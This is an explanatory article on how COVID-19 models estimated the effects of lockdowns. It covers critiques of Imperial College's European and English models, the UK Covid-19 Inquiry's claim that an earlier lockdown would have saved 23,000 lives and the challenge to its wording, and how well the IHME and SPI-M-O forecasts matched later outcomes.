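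They argue that R should not be constant after a lockdown, even if nobody's behaviour changes. For example, suppose that 90 of 100 infected people stay at home and infect 0.5 others each, while the other 10 are key workers who infect 1.1 each, and that the two groups don't infect each other. The average R is 0.56. After two rounds of infection, key workers make up a third of the infected and the average is 0.71. After four rounds, or about 26 days, it is 0.93. A model that assumes a constant R after lockdown can only fit a single value to this fall and rise. They raise a similar objection to the later Imperial model of England.

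Two surveys support Wood's timing. REACT-2 tested a random sample of people in England for antibodies and asked those who had them when their symptoms began. The Office for National Statistics survey used regular random testing to reconstruct when infections occurred. Both put the peaks of infection slightly earlier than Wood's method does. Only REACT-2 covers the first wave, because the other survey's reconstructions begin in June 2020. Some people may have misremembered dates, and some had probably mistaken an earlier cold for COVID-19, though Wood and colleagues argue that such errors are too few to explain the whole decline before lockdown.

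Wood and colleagues also estimated infections in ten countries from the exact dates of deaths. Infections peaked at lockdown only twice, in Belgium's first and Italy's second. R had dropped sharply before every lockdown, but it was clearly below 1 before the first lockdown only in England, Italy and the Netherlands. In most of the other countries it was near 1, so the evidence that infections would have fallen without a lockdown is weaker there. Wood and colleagues accept that lockdowns may have made infections fall faster. Sweden and Switzerland had broader waves with several peaks when they did not lock down.

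### Objections to the refits

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, said Wood and Flaxman disagreed because Wood used a longer delay from infection to death. Wood and colleagues replied that both papers used essentially the same delay, taken from the same study. This makes the rule for R the more likely cause of the disagreement.

A more serious objection is that smoothing can bias the timing. If R collapsed overnight on 24 March, a spline would spread the drop over the days on either side, and infections might seem to peak too early. Wyse, Temfack and colleagues (2025) raised this in the discussion published with Wood's paper, though they had found that his method worked well on 18 months of Irish deaths. They also asked how it would have performed in March 2020, with few deaths to work from and poor knowledge of the delay from infection to death. Wood had tested for the smoothing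 problem in earlier papers by simulating a surge followed by a sudden collapse, and reported that his method still got the timing right. The REACT-2 survey is better evidence because it does not rely on deaths.

Another contributor to the discussion argued that deaths alone cannot show when infections peaked, and that anyone who thinks voluntary caution made infections start to fall should test this against records of movement and use of health services. This is a fair demand, and it applies equally to the Imperial model, which also relied on deaths alone and assumed an answer to the question that such records might settle.

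*How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (2020) is more favourable to this kind of modelling. It compared two published models, including Flaxman's, with six variants. Models that let transmission fluctuate at random from day to day did better at predicting countries left out of the data, and their estimates were fairly stable when the inputs changed. This stability does not support the 81% estimate, because the *Nature* model allowed no such fluctuation.

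### The Imperial team's replies

*Nature* printed a reply from Flaxman and colleagues alongside the Swedish group's comment. Flaxman and Bhatt also gave their views on Gelman's blog in January 2021, when readers asked about a study that had found no clear benefit from compulsory stay-at-home orders and business closures beyond that of milder measures. The study compared eight countries with Sweden and South Korea, which had used only milder measures.

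Flaxman answered that by then there had been so many second and third lockdowns that anyone could see their effect in the graphs, and he gave Ireland as an example. He also warned against treating a lack of evidence for an effect as evidence of no effect, which is a reasonable caution about Chin's conclusions too. But judging the effect by eye has the same problem as using the step-shaped model, because governments impose lockdowns near the peak, when people are also growing more careful.

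Bhatt criticised the study for ignoring how close together governments had introduced their measures, the same problem that critics had found in his own paper. He added that the difference between compulsory and voluntary measures was very important but still very difficult to estimate, and that researchers needed surveys of how people behaved. This position is much more cautious than the sentence about lockdown's "identifiable" effect, and close to the critics' argument.

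Gelman, who shared Flaxman's scepticism about claims of no effect, questioned whether lockdown has a single effect. The effect of a stay-at-home order depends on what people would do without it. The order changes little if they are already at home, but may change a great deal if they are not. An average effect of 81% across 11 countries would therefore not show what an order would do in a twelfth.

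Later research supports this. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three methods to American data and found that methods without a comparison group tended to overstate the effect of interventions, because people were voluntarily changing their behaviour at the same time. The review *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* adds that governments chose measures in response to the epidemic, combined them in many ways and could not assign most of them at random.

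Flaxman, Mishra and Bhatt helped write a study of Europe's second wave, *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19*, which used 17 sensitivity analyses covering 86 sets of conditions. Its estimates were much smaller than 81%, including a 13% cut in transmission from night-time curfews. The team wrote in the study that nobody should base policy on estimates that are highly sensitive to modelling assumptions. By that standard, the 81% estimate was unfit to guide policy.

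None of the refits contradicts the finding that R fell by roughly three quarters or more across Europe in the spring of 2020 and went below 1. Immunity explains only a small part of that fall, so people must have cut their contacts drastically. Official measures and private caution both contributed, but the data on deaths are not enough to separate their effects.

Members of the Imperial team later estimated R from deaths in Britain, Sweden and Denmark without the steps, making no assumption about what had changed it. They then applied each country's pattern of transmission to the others. With Sweden's pattern, British deaths in the first wave would have roughly doubled, an increase of about 40,000. This estimate is rough because swapping the patterns treats Britain as if it shared Sweden's households and habits. It is still a better guide to what a stricter policy achieved than the 3.1 million,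 because it considers an alternative that a real country chose.

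## The 23,000 deaths attributed to a one-week delay

Besides applying Sweden's pattern of transmission to Britain, researchers can estimate the effect of a different policy by keeping the British policy and changing its date. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published in November 2025, about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England's first wave if lockdown had begun a week earlier. The Inquiry, a public investigation chaired by the former judge Baroness Hallett, took this figure from another Imperial College model. That model is far more detailed than the one behind the European estimate, but its R also depends heavily on the dates of government announcements.

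### Twelve dates on which transmission could turn

In *Report 41*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2020) extended the SEIR equations to cover care homes and hospital wards. Their model divides the population of each of England's seven health service regions into 19 groups: 17 age bands, care home residents and care home staff. Each group has 36 compartments, which follow people from infection through the stages of a hospital stay to recovery or death, so the simplest version tracks 684 numbers per region. The team fitted the model to daily deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, and swab and antibody tests, using a computer to adjust 26 parameters in each region until the output resembled the data.

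Twelve of those parameters describe one function, b(t), which replaces the β of the simple equations and scales how readily people infect each other on each day. The function is a series of connected straight lines whose slope can change on only 12 dates. In the spring of 2020 these were 16 March, when the government advised people to work from home, 23 March, when it announced the lockdown, 25 March, when the team judged the lockdown to be in full effect, and 11 May, when the first easing began. None of the dates represents the information campaign of 4 March, the mid-March request that people with symptoms isolate, or the closure of schools and pubs on 20 March.

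This model is less rigid than the European one, in which R could only jump. Transmission can fall gradually during the week after 16 March, but it cannot start falling earlier, and it cannot drop quickly at first and then level off. It can fall abruptly only from 23 to 25 March. In the fitted model, infections kept growing until just before lockdown, with R well above 1 in every region. Knock and colleagues concluded from this that, of all the measures England tried, only national lockdown consistently brought R below 1.

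### What moving the date did

The team then reran the fitted model with lockdown starting a week earlier or a week later. They published the results first in Report 41 and then in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, *Science Translational Medicine*, July 2021). The death tolls cover deaths up to 1 July 2020, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

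| | December 2020 | July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| First-wave deaths in England | 36,700 | 48,600 |
| Lockdown a week earlier | 15,700 (8,900 to 26,800) | 25,600 (15,900 to 38,400) |
| Lockdown a week later | 102,600 (66,400 to 154,800) | 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700) |
| Fatality rate at the start | 1.25% | 1.00% |
| Care home deaths if residents had half as much contact with outsiders | 44% fewer | little change |

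The 23,000 is the difference between 48,600 and 25,600 deaths, a reduction of 47%. The Inquiry later gave the reduction as 48%, perhaps calculated from unrounded output. In the December version it was 57%, though the number of lives saved was similar, at 21,000. Much of the rise in the baseline between versions probably reflects a broader count of deaths. The December version gave 51,000 deaths in England by 2 December 2020, while the later one gave more than 66,000.

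The estimate of 25,600 deaths under an earlier lockdown has an interval of 15,900 to 38,400, so locking down a week earlier would have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives, assuming that the model's structure is right. Revising a model can change such estimates a lot. In the December version, halving care home residents' contact with outsiders would have prevented 44% of their deaths, but in the version seven months later it would have made little difference, with a range from 30% fewer deaths to 24% more.

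Knock and colleagues noted that an earlier lockdown would have left more people susceptible, so it could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures. People who cited the figure afterwards rarely mentioned this condition. The 23,000 are deaths avoided by 1 July, and some of those people might have died the following winter.

Julian Tang, a virologist at the University of Leicester, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report 41* (2020) that the estimate "makes complete sense" to anyone used to fast-spreading pathogens. He was right about the direction, since acting a week sooner against an epidemic that doubles every few days saves many lives under almost any model. But this does not establish whether the number is 5,000 or 30,000.

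### Rebuilding the model with a flexible curve

The statisticians Simon Wood, who had also reworked the European model, and Ernst Wit, of the Università della Svizzera italiana, reimplemented Knock's model to find out how much its conclusions depended on its assumptions. Their version, described in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (Wood and Wit, 2021), left out the original's random variation, which matters little when thousands of people are infected. Fitting the original to all regions took more than 100 days of processor time, but the new version could run on a laptop in under a second, so they could change one assumption at a time and refit the model.

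They first checked the delays. Knock and colleagues had set the average time from infection to symptoms at 4.6 days, citing a paper whose own average was 5.5. They had also set the average time from symptoms to hospital at four days, but in the paper they cited, four days was the median. The model assumes that this delay follows an exponential distribution, in which a minority of patients wait much longer than the rest and pull the average up:

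$$\text{mean} = \frac{\text{median}}{\ln 2}$$

A median of four days from symptoms to hospital therefore means an average of 5.8. Wood and Wit used 6.5 days, based on the paper's separate medians for men and women. For the time from infection to symptoms, they used 5.8 days, based on a review of several studies. Together, these changes lengthened the average time from infection to hospital from 8.6 to 12.3 days. The infections behind the admissions would then have happened almost four days earlier on average, a large difference when the question is whether infections peaked before or after a particular Monday.

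They also objected to how little weight the model gave to the data. A fitted model has to allow for random scatter around its predictions, and Knock and colleagues set this scatter with a constant, κ:

$$\sigma^2 = \mu + \frac{\mu^2}{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 2$$

μ is the model's predicted number of deaths on a given day and σ is the standard deviation. If the model predicts 200 deaths, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 14. With κ at 2, it is about 140, so a day with 60 deaths would not be unusual. Wood and Wit found no evidence of scatter beyond chance in the hospital deaths. Allowing for so much scatter reduces the data's influence on the model's results and increases that of its other assumptions. The original model also treated each day's count of occupied beds as independent of the day before, although most patients in hospital today were there yesterday.

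Wood and Wit's largest change was to b(t), where they replaced the 12 bends with a spline, as Wood had done with the steps of the European model. They then added their other changes one at a time. With the spline alone, R was around 1 on the eve of the first lockdown, compared with far above 1 in the original. Shortening the time between one infection and the next, which the original had made too long, if anything made R fall below 1 slightly later. Once they had also corrected the delays, average R in England fell below 1 some days before lockdown, and infections were already falling when it began. The same happened before the second lockdown in November. The result held when they weakened the smoothing fourfold to check that it was not creating the early decline.

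The order in which Wood and Wit made their changes shows which criticisms matter most. The spline had the largest effect on the timing, and the delays accounted for the rest. The objection to the loose treatment of data is statistically sound but seems to have had less effect. Wood and Wit reported that their basic conclusions were the same with the original treatment of hospital beds.

Their model also fits some of the hospital data poorly, particularly in two northern regions, because like the original it leaves out infections caught in hospital, which at times accounted for a quarter of COVID-19 patients. They acknowledged this and concluded only that if this kind of model is a reasonable basis for dating the fall in R, then R probably fell below 1 before lockdown.

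### Infections traced back from deaths and symptoms

Wood had also tried a more direct method that needs no SEIR model. Like the European model, it works backwards from deaths, but it estimates only the smooth curve of fatal infections that best reproduces them, without a fatality rate or a list of policy dates. Wood repeated the analysis with three published versions of the delay between infection and death. Fatal infections in England again peaked before the first lockdown. Later records of more than 24,000 patients who died showed delays close to those Wood had used.

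The method dates only fatal infections, which would peak before infections in general if the fatality rate was falling. But Knock and colleagues estimated that the rate fell by about a fifth over the whole first wave, which is too gradual to move the peak by even a day.

Wood and Wit also shifted the symptom dates from the REACT-2 antibody survey back by 5.8 days and found that daily infections peaked around 15 March, about nine days before lockdown, while R fell below 1 about four days before lockdown. The two dates can differ because R reaches 1 only when the number of infected people stops growing. When people cut their contacts quickly, each infectious person infects fewer others per day, so daily infections can start to fall while the number of infectious people is still rising.

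A peak on 15 March would come before both the government's advice of 16 March and lockdown. The exact day depends on people's memories, but if it is roughly right, the decline began with the request to isolate or with people's own caution. Knock's model has no separate bend in the transmission rate for either.

### What the Imperial team changed

The journal version addressed two of the objections. Knock and colleagues added a stage before hospital in which patients no longer infect others, which shortened the time between infections, and they let the computer estimate κ. The estimate of R in London now fell below 1 before lockdown, and the estimates for the other regions on the eve of lockdown were slightly lower than in the earlier version, but the paper's main conclusions barely changed. According to Wood and Wit, the bends in b(t) and the two delays did not change. They also noted that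 the paper did not mention their work.

Knock and colleagues defended their approach by arguing that it combined many kinds of data, so no single biased source could distort the results. They also ran a separate check on their estimates of R and cited two other British studies in which only national lockdown consistently brought R below 1. Combining sources helps in estimating how many people caught the virus or how deadly it was, but it helps less in dating a turning point within a fortnight when the model allows turns on only three of those days.

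Apart from the dates, Wood and Wit objected to the 23,000 figure because the function b(t) absorbs everything that altered transmission, including the weather and people's fear of the virus. By moving its bends a week earlier, the modellers in effect assumed that spring weather and alarm at the news from Italy would have arrived a week sooner along with the government's orders. Wood and Wit concluded that nobody should use the model to make claims about deaths under other lockdown dates, and they offered no alternative figure. They also doubted that anyone could determine what had brought R below 1, because five official measures had come into force within three weeks, while England had no random testing.

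### The 2025 discussion

In 2025 Wood and colleagues made these arguments in a discussion paper in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*. The journal invites other statisticians to respond to such papers in print. They also argued more broadly that officials overstated the risk from the virus and understated the risk from the measures against it. They calculate that after the 2008 financial crisis, the gap in life expectancy between the richest tenth of areas and the rest widened by seven to nine weeks per person, or 9 to 12 million years of life across the UK. They fear that the larger economic shock of the pandemic will have a similar effect. Nobody can yet check this, and it is only weakly relevant to the one-week delay, because an earlier lockdown might also have been shorter.

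The mathematician Oliver Johnson of the University of Bristol made the most useful objection for judging the 23,000 figure. In *Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of 'Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'* (2025), he pointed out that a lockdown can save lives even if R would have dropped below 1 without it, because a faster decline means fewer deaths. In his example, the lockdown of early 2021, daily deaths in England peaked at 1,328 on 19 January and then fell by 28% a week, and 33,773 people died over the next 100 days. If deaths had fallen by only 10% a week, the total would have been 65,100.

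Johnson made clear that he invented the 10% figure, so the 31,000 extra deaths illustrate the principle rather than measure what that lockdown achieved. He also found that 32,052 of the 33,773 deaths came in the first 60 days. Lockdown's benefits therefore shrink quickly while its costs accumulate steadily. He agreed with Wood and colleagues that continuing suppression well into the summer of 2020 did not look optimal.

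Johnson's principle, which Wood and colleagues accept, limits what can be concluded from the early peak. Even if infections had stopped growing before 23 March, a stricter policy a week earlier could have made them fall sooner and faster.

### "Modelling has established"

The sentence that made the figure famous did not mention this dispute. In the executive summary of its report, the Inquiry wrote that modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. The paper had worded the claim more tentatively, and the wording became firmer as others repeated the figure. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* presented the deaths as among the consequences of the delay.

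| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Knock and colleagues | an earlier lockdown "could have reduced" deaths |
| Inquiry, main report | "estimated" that it "could have" |
| Inquiry, executive summary | modelling "has established" that deaths "would have been reduced" |
| Inquiry, In Brief summary | "Modelling shows" there "would have been" fewer deaths |
| BBC News | the delay "led to 23,000 more deaths" |

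Other reports also left out the uncertainty. *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* (Ireland, 2025), an article for the British Medical Association, gave both the 23,000 and the 48% without a range. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, however, quoted a more careful sentence, which introduced the reduction with "the evidence suggests". Critics quoted in GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* accepted modelling as a way to explore possibilities but wanted its limits stated clearly.

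The Inquiry also held that if the government had introduced restrictions before 16 March, the lockdown "might have been shorter or not necessary at all". That is hard to reconcile with the model behind the 23,000, in which every milder measure failed to bring R consistently below 1. Earlier advice would slow the epidemic in that model, but the country would still eventually need a lockdown. The possibility of avoiding one fits Wood and Wit's results better than Knock's.

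### The regulator's letter

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which had criticised the government over the slides of October 2020, challenged the wording in a letter to the Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, on 19 February 2026. The Inquiry is outside the regulator's legal remit, so the letter was only advice. The regulator's head, Ed Humpherson, stressed that it was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusions, including those on the timing of lockdown. He objected to the words "established" and "would have been reduced", which he said overstated confidence in the 48% and could mislead the public. He wrote that, beyond the interval around a model's estimate, there is a broader uncertainty that comes from the model's assumptions.

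Humpherson had also asked Neil Ferguson, one of the paper's senior authors, which measures the model had moved earlier. Ferguson confirmed that the scenario brought forward both the voluntary measures announced on 16 March and the lockdown by a week, to 9 March and 16 March respectively. Humpherson acknowledged that the paper had not spelled this out. The Inquiry's sentence describes a lockdown on 16 March but does not mention the earlier voluntary measures.

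A simplified calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose infections doubled every four days until 16 March and halved every two weeks once lockdown began on 23 March. The table shows how much locking down a week earlier would have cut total infections, for three guesses about the week between those dates, when only the advice applied.

| Infections in the week after the advice | Only lockdown moved a week earlier | Advice and lockdown both moved |
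|---|---|---|
| Doubled every eight days | 50% | 70% |
| Held steady | 21% | 70% |
| Fell as fast as under lockdown | 0% | 70% |

The right-hand column is constant because moving everything a week earlier removes a week of early growth, which divides the wave by 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. Knock's model gave a smaller cut, perhaps partly because care home outbreaks kept growing during lockdown, so the percentages are only a guide to how the two scenarios differ. The more the advice had slowed the spread, the less an earlier lockdown alone would have reduced deaths.

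Wood and Wit's finding therefore weakens the Inquiry's statement far more than it weakens Ferguson's scenario. If R fell below 1 before lockdown, moving lockdown alone might have saved well under 23,000 lives. That many lives could still have been saved in Ferguson's scenario, but only if people had responded on 9 March as they did a week later. England had recorded its first COVID-19 death only four days before 9 March, so many people might have been less willing to change their habits.

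### The Inquiry's reply

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted that "established" was too definitive and blamed the effort to condense an 800-page report, whose main text had used more cautious language. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page gives his reply the same date as the letter.

He conceded less about the scenario. He wrote that the paper had not made clear that it accounted for voluntary restrictions, and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position". The paper's lack of clarity is a fair excuse, since a reader could easily have made the same mistake. But Ferguson had been a witness, so the Inquiry could have asked him. Ferguson's confirmation does change what the 23,000 refers to, and a more cautious verb would not have corrected the mistake.

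Connah maintained that Baroness Hallett had relied on all the evidence, written and oral, and had used the model only to illustrate a broader finding. Hallett had accepted a consensus among the witnesses that lockdown should have come a week earlier, and concluded that this would have saved many thousands of lives. That conclusion is much better supported than the figure of 23,000. In the table's middle row, where the advice had already stopped the growth, an earlier lockdown alone still cuts infections by a fifth, which would be about 10,000 of the 48,600 deaths. The conclusion fails only if the advice was working nearly as well as lockdown later did, but Wood and Wit's own estimate of R continued to fall after 23 March.

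The Inquiry, which has eight more reports to come, promised stronger checks on statistics in the summaries that accompany its reports and said it would publish the reply beside its report on decision-making. Such checks should catch a word like "established", but they would not have revealed which measures the model had moved. That information was in neither the paper nor the report, and Humpherson learned it only by asking Ferguson.

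## Forecasts and scenarios compared with what happened

Death counts cannot confirm or refute the 23,000 figure, but forecasts can be compared with what happened, and so can scenario projections whose conditions later came about. American forecasts from spring 2020 were too low for deaths and too high for hospital patients. British projections from 2021 had ranges so wide that they were hard to use, and in one case the outcome still fell outside the range.

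### A bell curve from Wuhan

On 26 March 2020 IHME, a research institute in Seattle, published estimates of deaths and hospital demand for every US state over the next four months. Its paper, *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator days and deaths* (2020), presented them as the first of their kind. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* explains why the institute avoided the usual SEIR equations. Most SEIR models projected that nearly everyone would catch the virus unless governments acted. They also could not easily represent how people would respond, so they could not predict when deaths would peak. IHME instead fitted a curve to the deaths recorded so far and extended it.

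The institute's technical description, *Appendix B* (2020), gives the curve for a place's daily death rate on day t:

$$D'(t) = \frac{p\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\pi}}\; e^{-\alpha^2 (t-\beta)^2}$$

Here p is the total death rate once the wave is over, β is the day of the peak, and α sets how steeply deaths rise. Daily deaths follow the bell curve of the normal distribution. The curve is symmetrical, so deaths fall after the peak as fast as they rose before it, and half of all deaths come after the peak.

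In late March most states had recorded too few deaths to show when deaths would peak. The team therefore tied the date of the peak to how long each place had taken to impose four kinds of restriction after its death rate passed 0.31 per million. They scaled this delay so that Wuhan, whose wave supplied the original curve, had a value of 1. If a state had not yet imposed all four, they assumed it would do so within a week. On 17 April they extended this to three weeks.

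The two sides of an epidemic curve need not match, because the rise depends on R before people change their behaviour and the fall depends on R afterwards. With Report 9's timings, infections double every four days when R is 2.4. For infections to halve every four days, R would have to fall to about 0.14, meaning that seven infected people would together infect only one other. At an R of 0.7, infections would halve only every two weeks.

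In the second week of April, the United States was recording about 2,000 deaths a day, and IHME projected a total of about 60,000 US deaths by early August. A bell curve with that peak and total falls to about 430 deaths a day within three weeks. According to The BMJ, the United States was still averaging about 1,900 a day in early May.

The IHME team noticed the problem during April. Aravkin (2020), an IHME mathematician, wrote that some peaks were wider than a bell curve and some were lopsided. The team responded by adding together 13 copies of the fitted bell, with peaks two days apart and a separate weight for each. The sum could have a flat top, but each copy still fell as fast as it had risen, so the curve still dropped steeply after the last peak.

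### Ventilators and field hospitals

According to Anchorage Daily News' *America's most influential coronavirus model just revised its estimates downward* (2020), the White House relied partly on IHME for its estimate that 100,000 to 240,000 Americans would die. Michigan Public (2020) also singled out the work of IHME's director, Christopher Murray, among the models behind the projection that Deborah Birx presented on 31 March. States with few modellers of their own used IHME's figures to plan.

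Officials in one state, speaking anonymously, told reporters that the federal government had used IHME's projections against them. They cited emails and documents in which federal officials pointed to the projections as evidence that the state needed thousands fewer ventilators and beds than its own models suggested. Models could differ widely. For the District of Columbia, IHME projected a peak on 16 April with a need for 107 ventilators. The city's chosen model projected a peak on 28 June with a need for 1,453.

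Elsewhere the projections were too high. The Hill's *Models under scrutiny as coronavirus gets more politicized* reported in May 2020 that several states had relied on them to build field hospitals or buy millions of dollars' worth of ventilators, much of which went unused. Some states needed only a tenth or a twentieth of the hospital capacity IHME had projected.

A model can overstate beds and understate deaths at the same time if it calculates beds from deaths using the wrong ratio. IHME's revision of 6 April suggests the ratio was a problem. The projected death toll fell by about an eighth, from roughly 93,000 to 82,000, but the projected peak need for ordinary hospital beds fell by almost half, and that for intensive-care beds fell from 40,000 to 29,000.

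### The warning of 14 April

In *Caution Warranted*, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) wrote that the projections came from "a statistical model with no epidemiologic basis". They objected that the model assumed a policy would be equally effective everywhere. China had sealed off Wuhan after only 17 recorded deaths, and few American states were taking comparable measures.

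They also compared the method with Farr's law, an old rule under which epidemics rise and fall along a normal curve. Many different normal curves fit the early part of an epidemic about equally well but lead to very different totals. IHME's forecast of deaths in New York showed this instability when it rose from 10,243 to 15,546 in three days. Theo Vos of IHME replied, in KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*, that such changes were well within the published ranges. The first New York range, 5,167 to 26,444, did include both figures, but it was too wide to be much help to anyone deciding how many ventilators to order.

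Jewell and colleagues' point about immunity had the most serious implications. They noted that the projections implied that fewer than 5% of people would be infected. At Report 9's fatality rate, 81,000 deaths would mean about nine million infections, or less than 3% of Americans. Nearly everyone would still be susceptible when restrictions ended, but the bell curve used for the projections could not show a second wave.

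### Three quarters of states outside the range

IHME published a 95% interval with each projection, so about 5% of outcomes should have fallen outside the intervals. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared the intervals with the deaths that states reported the next day.

| Date forecast a day ahead | States inside the interval | States with fewer deaths | States with more deaths |
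|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 17 April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 May | 45% | 47% | 8% |

For the first version of the model, the results for between 51% and 76% of states fell outside the forecast intervals. Forecasts did not reliably improve as the date came nearer. For 1 April, the intervals issued three days earlier contained 43% of the results, while those issued one day earlier contained 24%.

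The intervals missed so often partly because, according to *Appendix B*, they described uncertainty about the smooth curve and left out the scatter of daily counts around it. A state whose curve is at five deaths will often report two or nine because of chance or late paperwork. The misses therefore show that the published ranges were far too narrow as ranges for daily deaths, but not that the curve was wrong in three quarters of states.

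From 5 April the institute based its intervals on how far the model had missed when run on earlier data. For the rest of April, the share of states whose outcomes fell inside the next-day interval ranged from 82% to 100%. Marchant and colleagues found that this came from wider intervals, and that the central estimates were no more accurate than before.

Other forecasters also predicted deaths poorly. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) evaluated four models of daily deaths in New York State between 25 March and 5 June. Only 10.2% of the predictions came within 10% of the true number, and no model was clearly more accurate than the others.

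### Was it a forecast at all?

The philosopher Andrew Schroeder defended the model in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021), arguing that its critics had misread it. He pointed out that the heading on IHME's website was "COVID-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020". Full social distancing meant strict stay-at-home orders, closed schools and closed non-essential businesses in every state, which never happened. On this reading, the projection of 60,000 deaths was a best case. The 107,000 deaths that the United States had recorded by the end of May cannot refute it, and the 47,000 additional deaths would be the result of not meeting the condition.

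Schroeder, who disclosed that he had worked with Murray, admitted that the institute itself had described its work as forecasting. Its paper had "forecasting" in the title, and Murray answered critics by saying, "We were willing to make a forecast." Schroeder is right that the White House misused the model by citing it to support a short extension of much weaker measures.

The condition cannot explain the failed next-day intervals, because whether states kept people at home in May could not affect how many died on 1 April. It explains only part of the error in the total. At the end of April, according to GeekWire, IHME was projecting 72,433 deaths by 4 August. The official count reached 69,925 within days. Deaths trail infections by about three weeks, so most of those people had caught the virus before mid-April, when restrictions were at their strictest and states had not begun to reopen.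 Some states never imposed the full set of restrictions, which supports Schroeder's argument, but the bell curve was failing before states began to reopen.

### The replacement

On 4 May IHME added a transmission model of the SEIR type to the curve, and its projection almost doubled.

| Date of projection | US deaths by August 2020 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 |
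| 6 April | 82,000 | 49,000 to 136,000 |
| Mid-April | 68,000 | 30,188 to 175,965 |
| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092 to 242,890 |
| 20 May | 143,357 | 115,378 to 207,364 |

The United States passed 150,000 deaths in the last days of July. In IHME's *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States* (2020), Emmanuela Gakidou, one of the institute's lead modellers, attributed most of the increase in projected deaths to the end of strict distancing. The institute also acknowledged that peaks were proving flatter and longer than it had expected. The new version's forecasts were too high at first. Marchant and colleagues found that 71% of states reported deaths below its prediction interval on 4 May.

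At the end of May, IHME replaced the bell curve with a flexible line that linked deaths to cases. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared this version with other models that covered many countries. Among models released in July, IHME's had a typical error in total deaths of 10.6% after six weeks and 23.7% after 12 weeks. Imperial College's error after 12 weeks was 98.8%, mostly because it projected too many deaths. Several of the researchers worked at IHME and were evaluating their own model, but they published the data and code.

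One suggested reason that transmission models tend to predict too high is that they let infections keep doubling, while real people become careful and governments impose rules as an epidemic worsens. Few COVID-19 models included these responses.

### July 2021: between 100 and 10,000 admissions a day

England planned to lift most of its remaining restrictions on 19 July 2021. SPI-M-O, the modelling subgroup of the government's scientific emergency committee, SAGE, collected projections from four models. *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*, a 2025 commentary by Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell, compares those projections with what happened. The projected peaks ranged from 100 to 10,000 hospital admissions a day, and the actual peak was about 1,000. Streicher and colleagues criticised the range as too wide to plan around.

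The modellers had said much the same about their own results. SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021) called the scale of the coming wave "highly uncertain" and warned that small changes in assumptions about behaviour and vaccines produced very large differences. The final-size equation shows why, because the share of susceptible people infected is most sensitive to R when R is only slightly above 1. An R of 1.1 leads to the infection of 18% of those still susceptible, and an R of 1.4 to 51%. Similarly, if a vaccine prevents 90% of hospital admissions instead of 95%, twice as many vaccinated people are admitted. Together, these two modest changes increase admissions almost sixfold.

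The University of Warwick's *Road Map Scenarios and Sensitivity* (2021) isolated the effect of behaviour by modelling seven patterns of how quickly people might give up their precautions. The slowest return to normal gave a peak of 668 hospital admissions a day and the most abrupt gave 2,490, and the actual peak fell between them. In modelling by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (2021), behaviour was also one of the most important influences on the wave.

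Streicher and colleagues make a stronger criticism, which is that actual admissions were above the top of the projected range for the first fortnight, until about the end of July. Most of the people admitted in those weeks had caught the virus before or soon after the rules changed, so this part of the projection depended least on guesses about behaviour. The range was therefore too narrow in the weeks the modellers could project from data, although it became enormously wide once they had to rely more on such guesses.

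The record on case forecasts is mixed. The advisers had written that infections would "almost certainly remain extremely high" for the rest of the summer. Daily cases had already peaked, at a seven-day average of 44,876 on 16 July, and then ran at around 30,000 from August to November. Streicher and colleagues count this as a miss, but 30,000 a day is two thirds of the peak, and "extremely high" is too vague to score. On 18 July, Neil Ferguson wrongly told a BBC interviewer that 100,000 cases a day was almost inevitable.

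Other statements from that month proved correct. In advice now among the files of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, SAGE called it almost certain that deaths would peak well below the level of January 2021 if no new variant took over, and they did. The advice also weakens the complaint by Streicher and colleagues that planners who followed the upper figure would have prepared 9,000 beds too many. (This confuses daily admissions with beds. Patients stay for several days, so the true excess would have been several times larger.) SAGE advised agreeing in advance on levels of admissions that would trigger further action, which takes few resources if the wave stays small.

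### December 2021: 600 to 6,000 deaths a day

The Omicron variant reached Britain in late 2021. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19* (2021), dated 15 December, estimated that infections were doubling about every two days. England was then under "Plan B", a set of light restrictions. A government briefing in the files of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry summarised what SPI-M-O expected if ministers did nothing more. Ministers did not tighten the rules, so those expectations can be compared with what happened.

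| Daily peak in England | Projected under Plan B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 600,000 to 2 million | – |
| Hospital admissions | 3,000 to 10,000 | about 2,000 |
| Deaths | 600 to 6,000 | 202 |

The 202 is a seven-day average from Streicher and colleagues, who also report that about 10% of England's hospital patients died in this wave. Dividing the deaths by that share gives the rough figure for admissions.

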